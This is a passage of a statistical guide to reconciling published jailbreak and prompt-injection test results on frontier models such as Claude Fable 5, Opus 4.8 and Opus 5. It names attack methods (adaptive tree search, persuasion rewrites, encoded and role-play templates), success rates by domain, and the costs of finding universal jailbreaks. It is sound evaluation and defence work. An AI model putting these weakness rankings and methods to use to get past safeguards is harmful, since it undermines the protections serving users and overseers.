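More scenarios would also help, but lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successes. By the earlier sample-size formula, a paired comparison needs more than 1,000 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models with true rates of 1% and 0.1%. A tester who can't run that many should report that the test doesn't distinguish the models, and give the upper bound for each, along with the attackers, the safeguards and the number of attempts per scenario.

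## Resolving conflicting verdicts on the same models

Published tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 candidate attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an updated version of the Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 red-team study mentioned near the beginning, reports 620 confirmed harmful responses from the same model. To find out whether two such results really conflict, a reader can compare the tests on six points, in this order:

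1. Estimand: which probability does each score estimate, for which goals, and for which version of the target with which safeguards?
2. Attacker: did it adapt to the target, and on which models did anyone develop or select the attacks?
3. Budget: how many attempts did the attacker have, and does the score count attempts or goals?
4. Judge: what counted as a success, and how often was the judge wrong on each model?
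5. Variation: what did the testers repeat, and what did they run only once?
6. Interval: how large is the gap compared with the uncertainty that remains?

A mismatch early in the list can make the later steps pointless. For example, if one score is a share of attacks and the other is a share of requests, a confidence interval for the gap between them is meaningless.

### Two tests of Claude Fable 5

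Timm and colleagues counted attacks. They classed an attack as universal if it worked on at least 4 of 8 requests in one of the five domains, then on at least 12 of another 24, and finally on at least 54 (75%) of all 72 requests in that domain.

Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), counted how many harmful requests led to a successful attack. An open model without safety training attacked Fable 5 using TAP, the tree search described earlier, for up to three rounds per request. It succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. Franco calls each search an attempt, but this report calls it a run because one search can send the target about two dozen messages.

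| | Timm and colleagues | Franco, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Attacks that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Requests on which a search succeeded |
| Goals | 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks | 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm |
| Attacker | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques, all fixed in advance | A language model that adapts to the target's replies |
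| Budget | Each candidate tried on 8 requests per domain, and on more only if it passed | Up to three rounds of refinement per request |
| Judge | Three scores from GPT-5.4 mini | At least four of five language models |
| Repeats | One sample of candidates | One campaign |
| Result for Fable 5 | 0 universal jailbreaks | 5.02% of requests |

These results estimate different quantities, which is enough to make them compatible. Suppose each of the 1,500 candidates worked on 5% of requests. In any one domain, a candidate would pass the first stage about once in 2,700 tries and would practically never pass the second. Timm and colleagues would still have found no universal jailbreaks, even though an attacker who tried all 1,500 candidates on one request would almost certainly succeed if the candidates succeeded independently of one another.

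The studies also agree where they overlap most. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running such a search for every candidate would have taken too many resources. When Franco used static attacks on Fable 5, such as encoded text and fixed role-play templates, only 17 of 46,956 attempts succeeded (0.04%). Success also depended on the attack's goal. In cybersecurity, the only category clearly shared by both studies, Franco's tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of requests. Nearly two-thirds of its successes came from three categories that Timm and colleagues didn't test: ethical and social harms, harmful advice and manipulation, and child safety.

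Models can also differ in robustness when a test finds no universal jailbreaks against any of them. Timm and colleagues found none against Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, so their test doesn't separate the two. Franco's tree search does, because it succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8.

The two studies may have tested Fable 5 with different safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that Anthropic redeployed the model on 1 July, after the US government lifted its restrictions. According to the security company F5, the redeployed model had a new classifier that sends prompts about finding vulnerabilities or writing exploit code to Opus 4.8. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 two weeks later, and the service rejected all their unmodified requests before the model produced any text. Their result therefore describes Fable 5 together with its filters. If Franco's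 first round took place before July, it tested a different set of safeguards.

### How the two judges affect the verdict

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. It counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. At these error rates, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests has an expected score of 69% (0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10), which is below the 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold.

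In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average and reach 75% less than one time in ten. This may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had universal jailbreaks in all four other domains, had none in biology. It can't fully explain this, because ten candidates did qualify in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The services for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also blocked most of the unmodified biology requests, so their biology safeguards may really be stronger.

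Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. Their data support this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successes. But the labelled responses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no real successes, so nobody knows how many the judge would miss on those models.

Franco used a scoring model during the attack and then sent every apparent success to five judges from different companies. A success counted if at least four judges agreed. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, accepted 20.0% of the responses, while the other four accepted between 58.3% and 66.5%, so an attack usually needed all four of the others to accept it. The panel removed many false positives, but it couldn't recover successes that the scoring model had missed.

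A judge can misread one model's style more often than another's, as happened with Claude 2.1 in the study described earlier. Bias in the panel can therefore change the gaps between models, although Franco argues that it doesn't because it affects all models in the same direction. Franco's better evidence comes from changing the number of votes required. Attacks on Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under every rule, from one vote to all five.

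### The matched comparison with Fable 5.1

Franco added Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and tested it with only two of the four attack families, so comparing all the confirmed successes would be unfair. The matched subset contains only those two, tree search and persuasion. Persuasion rewrites the request once using a persuasive argument and doesn't use the target's replies. All three models faced both attacks on the same 7,826 requests.

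| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Pooled, one judge's vote is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Pooled, all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Tree search, answered requests only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Opus 4.8. This is the best-supported result because both models faced the same attacker model. Under tree search the gap is 3.5 points, with an interval of about 2.7 to 4.3 if all requests are independent. Requests in the same category are probably related, so a more cautious calculation treats each category as one observation. The ten category gaps average 3.7 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.8, which still excludes zero. Neither interval accounts for variation between campaigns,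 since Franco ran only one against each model.

The evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 is weaker, because Franco replaced the attacker model between the two rounds. He and colleagues' equal-budget experiments showed that such a change can raise an attack's success rate by more than 20 points. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help tree search and persuasion about equally, whereas the gap between the two Fable models is much larger under persuasion. But a persuasion attack has only one message, so its success may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Franco also notes that tree search succeeded less often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 (5.5%, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5), which a stronger attacker wouldn't explain. The targets probably differ, but the study can't show by how much. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the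 question, but Franco hasn't done this.

The scoring model that guided the tree search also changed. In the Fable 5 round, it flagged about 656 successes, of which the panel rejected 263. Each of these false successes may have ended a search that would have succeeded later. If all 263 searches had gone on to succeed, Fable 5's rate would have been 8.4%, nearly closing the gap with Fable 5.1's 8.75% but not changing the order.

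Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is weaker depends on the analysis. The pooled order reverses if one or two votes are enough to count an attack as successful. Under tree search, the models are 0.2 points apart, and giving each category equal weight puts Opus 4.8 at 8.4% and Fable 5.1 at 7.8%. The choice is easier for someone worried about cyberattacks, because the two attacks together succeeded on 9.2% of cyberattack requests against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1.

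The last row of the table leaves out requests to which the model returned nothing. Franco concludes from it that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes mostly from declining to answer. This helps explain how Fable 5 resists attacks, but the rates over all requests are the right ones for comparing security, because an attack that is blocked has failed. The last row also doesn't compare the models on the same goals, since they answered different sets of requests.

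### The price of a universal jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The $58 is the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The post says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds in only one, and no attack on Grok 4.5 qualified in biology.

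The technical report by Timm and colleagues also estimates what a more economical attacker would spend. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on 103 in total. The sample of 103 gives an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak that truly works 85% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n/W × D

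where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first screen, and n is the number of candidates. W adds up each candidate's estimated chance of passing both tests, so n/W is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try. D is a correction for related candidates.

In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.05, 100 of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, and W is 20. The attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs $0.875, and expects to try 50 candidates. The expected total is about $44 before the correction.

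The correction is meant to stop ten versions of one idea from counting as ten separate weaknesses:

D = Σ w(u) w(v) r(u, v) / Σ w(v)²

w is a candidate's estimated chance of passing both tests. The sum in the numerator covers all pairs of candidates, including each candidate paired with itself. The overlap r is the number of techniques two candidates share divided by the number that appear in either, after removing techniques common to all candidates. If ten jailbreaks have the same w and no overlap, D is 1. If every pair of different jailbreaks has an overlap of 0.5, D is (10 + 90 × 0.5)/10, or 5.5, and the estimated cost rises by the same factor.

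This correction doesn't belong in an estimate of how many tries an attacker needs. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random needs the same number of tries on average whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity does make the estimate less certain, and it may help the developer, who could block all ten with one fix, so it is worth reporting separately.

The choice between the two measures can also change which domain looks weakest. For Grok 4.5, the launch post gives $24 for cyberattacks and describes cyberattacks as the model's weakest domain. The longer formula gives $206 for cyberattacks and $102 for chemical weapons, so chemical weapons look like the weaker of the two. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, the order of the models stayed the same.

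The lower bound of $14,200 is harder to justify. With no universal jailbreaks found, W would be zero and the cost infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, following the rule of three. The expected search is then 1,000/3, or 333 candidates. An attacker who skips the screen makes 103 attempts per candidate, while one who uses it makes only about 8 if hardly any candidates pass. The bound with the screen should therefore be about 13 times lower, but the report gives $14,200 for both attackers and for every model, although the price of an attempt varies. If $14,200 is right without the screen, the formula implies roughly $1,100 with it, which is only two to four times the report's estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains where it broke.

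Timm and colleagues also write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least this much. But the calculation gives a lower limit only for the average cost, and a particular attacker may pay less. If 0.3% of candidates work, the average search takes 333 candidates, but one attacker in ten will succeed within the first 35.

The counts allow a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on prices or the cost formula. None of the 1,000 random candidates was universal against Fable 5, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the universal share. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 1.8%, with an interval of 1.1% to 2.8%. Universal jailbreaks in this pool are therefore probably at least three or four times rarer against Fable 5, unless related candidates have made the intervals much too narrow.

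### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts

Attack success rates of 4.7% and 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 can also seem contradictory. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, both come from a Gray Swan test in which the rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Willison gives the figures for two competitors from the same chart. The last two columns of the table below show what the rates would be if every attempt at every goal had the same independent chance of success.

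| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Expected at 10 | Expected at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% in 100 (1 − 0.953^100). The actual rate is only slightly lower at ten attempts but 36 points lower at 100. This suggests that some goals are much harder than others, or that repeated attempts at a goal tend to fail together because the attacks are similar.

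The goals might vary greatly in difficulty. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest, the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. A smoother spread of difficulty fits less well, since a beta distribution that matches the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100. Three figures aren't enough to prove that 37% of the goals are out of reach, and a different attacker might achieve them.

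The size of Opus 4.5's advantage also depends on the number of attempts. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 2.7 times that against Opus 4.5 at one attempt, but only 1.5 times at 100. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate at every number of attempts shown. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly equal at one attempt, but GPT-5.1 had the lower rate at 10 and 100.

The attacks came from a public competition, and Gray Swan selected those that had worked on several models. They were strong, but they didn't adapt to Opus 4.5 during the test. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic also reports a computer-use test in which an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker never succeeded with extended thinking on, but it succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios with it off.

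The 0% doesn't contradict the 63%, since the tasks and attacks were different. The 0% is also very uncertain. The percentages in that test are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which implies 14 scenarios, and no successes in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. On the same test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without safeguards and 92.9% with them. This is a difference of one scenario, which is too small to show that the safeguards helped the attacker.

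Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5 gives a third kind of figure. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website. This avoids giving a model credit for attacks it never encountered, but it also means that the models' rates are based on different sets of attacks.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on different tasks

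Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on several surfaces, the kinds of environment an agent works in. Probes are filters that check what the agent reads for injected instructions. All results below are with extended thinking on.

| Surface and safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, by attempt | Opus 4.8, by scenario | Opus 5, by attempt | Opus 5, by scenario |
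|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, none | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | 200 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, none | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | 200 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, none | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

A news report could accurately cite either 2% or 63% from this table as Opus 4.8's attack success rate. With auto mode on in the browser, both models' rates were at or near zero. Switching off extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's rate per attempt from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

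Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every row, so it appears more robust whichever surface is chosen. The evidence is strongest for the browser, where the gap is 70 scenarios out of 129. It is weaker for computer use, which had only 14 scenarios. A mid-p McNemar test on the computer-use results without safeguards gives p = 0.016 if Opus 5's one broken scenario was among the seven that broke on Opus 4.8, and p = 0.039 if it wasn't.

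The coding results may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic tuned that attacker on earlier models and then used it on the latest ones in the same 40 scenarios. The card doesn't say which earlier models Anthropic used, but if Opus 4.8 was one of them, the attacks were better suited to it than to Opus 5.

The table also shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Adding a filter shouldn't help an attacker, yet with probes on, the number of scenarios that broke rose from 7 to 8 for Opus 4.8 in computer use and from 8 to 11 of 40 for Claude Mythos 5 in coding. Differences of about this size between models may therefore be due to chance, such as the 13 coding scenarios that broke on Opus 5 compared with 8 on Mythos 5. The browser results given earlier favour Opus 5 over Mythos 5 by a much larger margin.

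### The Gray Swan comparison across companies

Anthropic compares its models with those of other companies on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, the static set of 1,130 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder reports 2.8% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark.

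Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any effect of this difference would probably have favoured the other companies and so wouldn't explain Anthropic's lead.

The choice of attacks is a more serious concern. Participants in the competition attacked a group of models, and the benchmark keeps attacks that worked on many of them. Suppose four of five models share a weakness and the fifth has a different one that is just as easy to exploit. The benchmark would keep attacks on the shared weakness and drop those that worked only on the fifth model, making that model look more robust than it is. There is no evidence that this happened with Claude, but a static benchmark built this way can't rule it out. Opus 5 was easier to break in Anthropic's own browser tests, where attackers succeeded in 8.5%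 of scenarios within ten attempts.

The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, which also limits precision because attacks in the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the attacks in each scenario either all succeed or all fail against a given model, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are vulnerable in completely different scenarios. The 18-point gap between them would then have an interval of roughly 2 to 34 points. Opus 5's lead is therefore probably real for attacks of this kind, but its size is uncertain. The differences among Opus 5 (2.0%), Mythos 5 (2.6%) and Fable 5 (2.8%) are too small to rank those models.

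The developers' own reports contain no adaptive counterpart to the Gray Swan ranking. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single prompt-injection score, for known attacks on connectors, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's adaptive tests cover only Claude. Gray Swan's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon can't be used to extend the ranking to newer models, because they come from a jailbreak test with different goals.

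### A reporting checklist

Most of these conflicts would have been easy to resolve if the reports had included the following:

1. The probability each score estimates, in one sentence, with the goals, the exact version of the target, its safeguards and settings, and the test dates.
2. The models on which anyone developed, tuned or selected the attacks, and whether any model in the comparison was among them.
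3. The attacker model and the scorer that guided it. If either changes, rerun the older targets before comparing them with new ones.
4. The success rate at one attempt and at the full budget, with the number of scenarios broken as well as the percentage of attempts.
5. The number of blocked or empty responses, which should stay in the denominator of the main score.
6. The judge's error rates on each target, and the ranking under a stricter and a more lenient definition of success.
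7. The number of independent scenarios and campaigns, and an interval calculated from them.
8. For a result of zero, the upper bound on the success rate. If the report converts this into money, it should also give the prices and a formula that reproduces the figure.
9. The outcome of every run by goal, so that others can pair the results, regroup the goals or change their weights.
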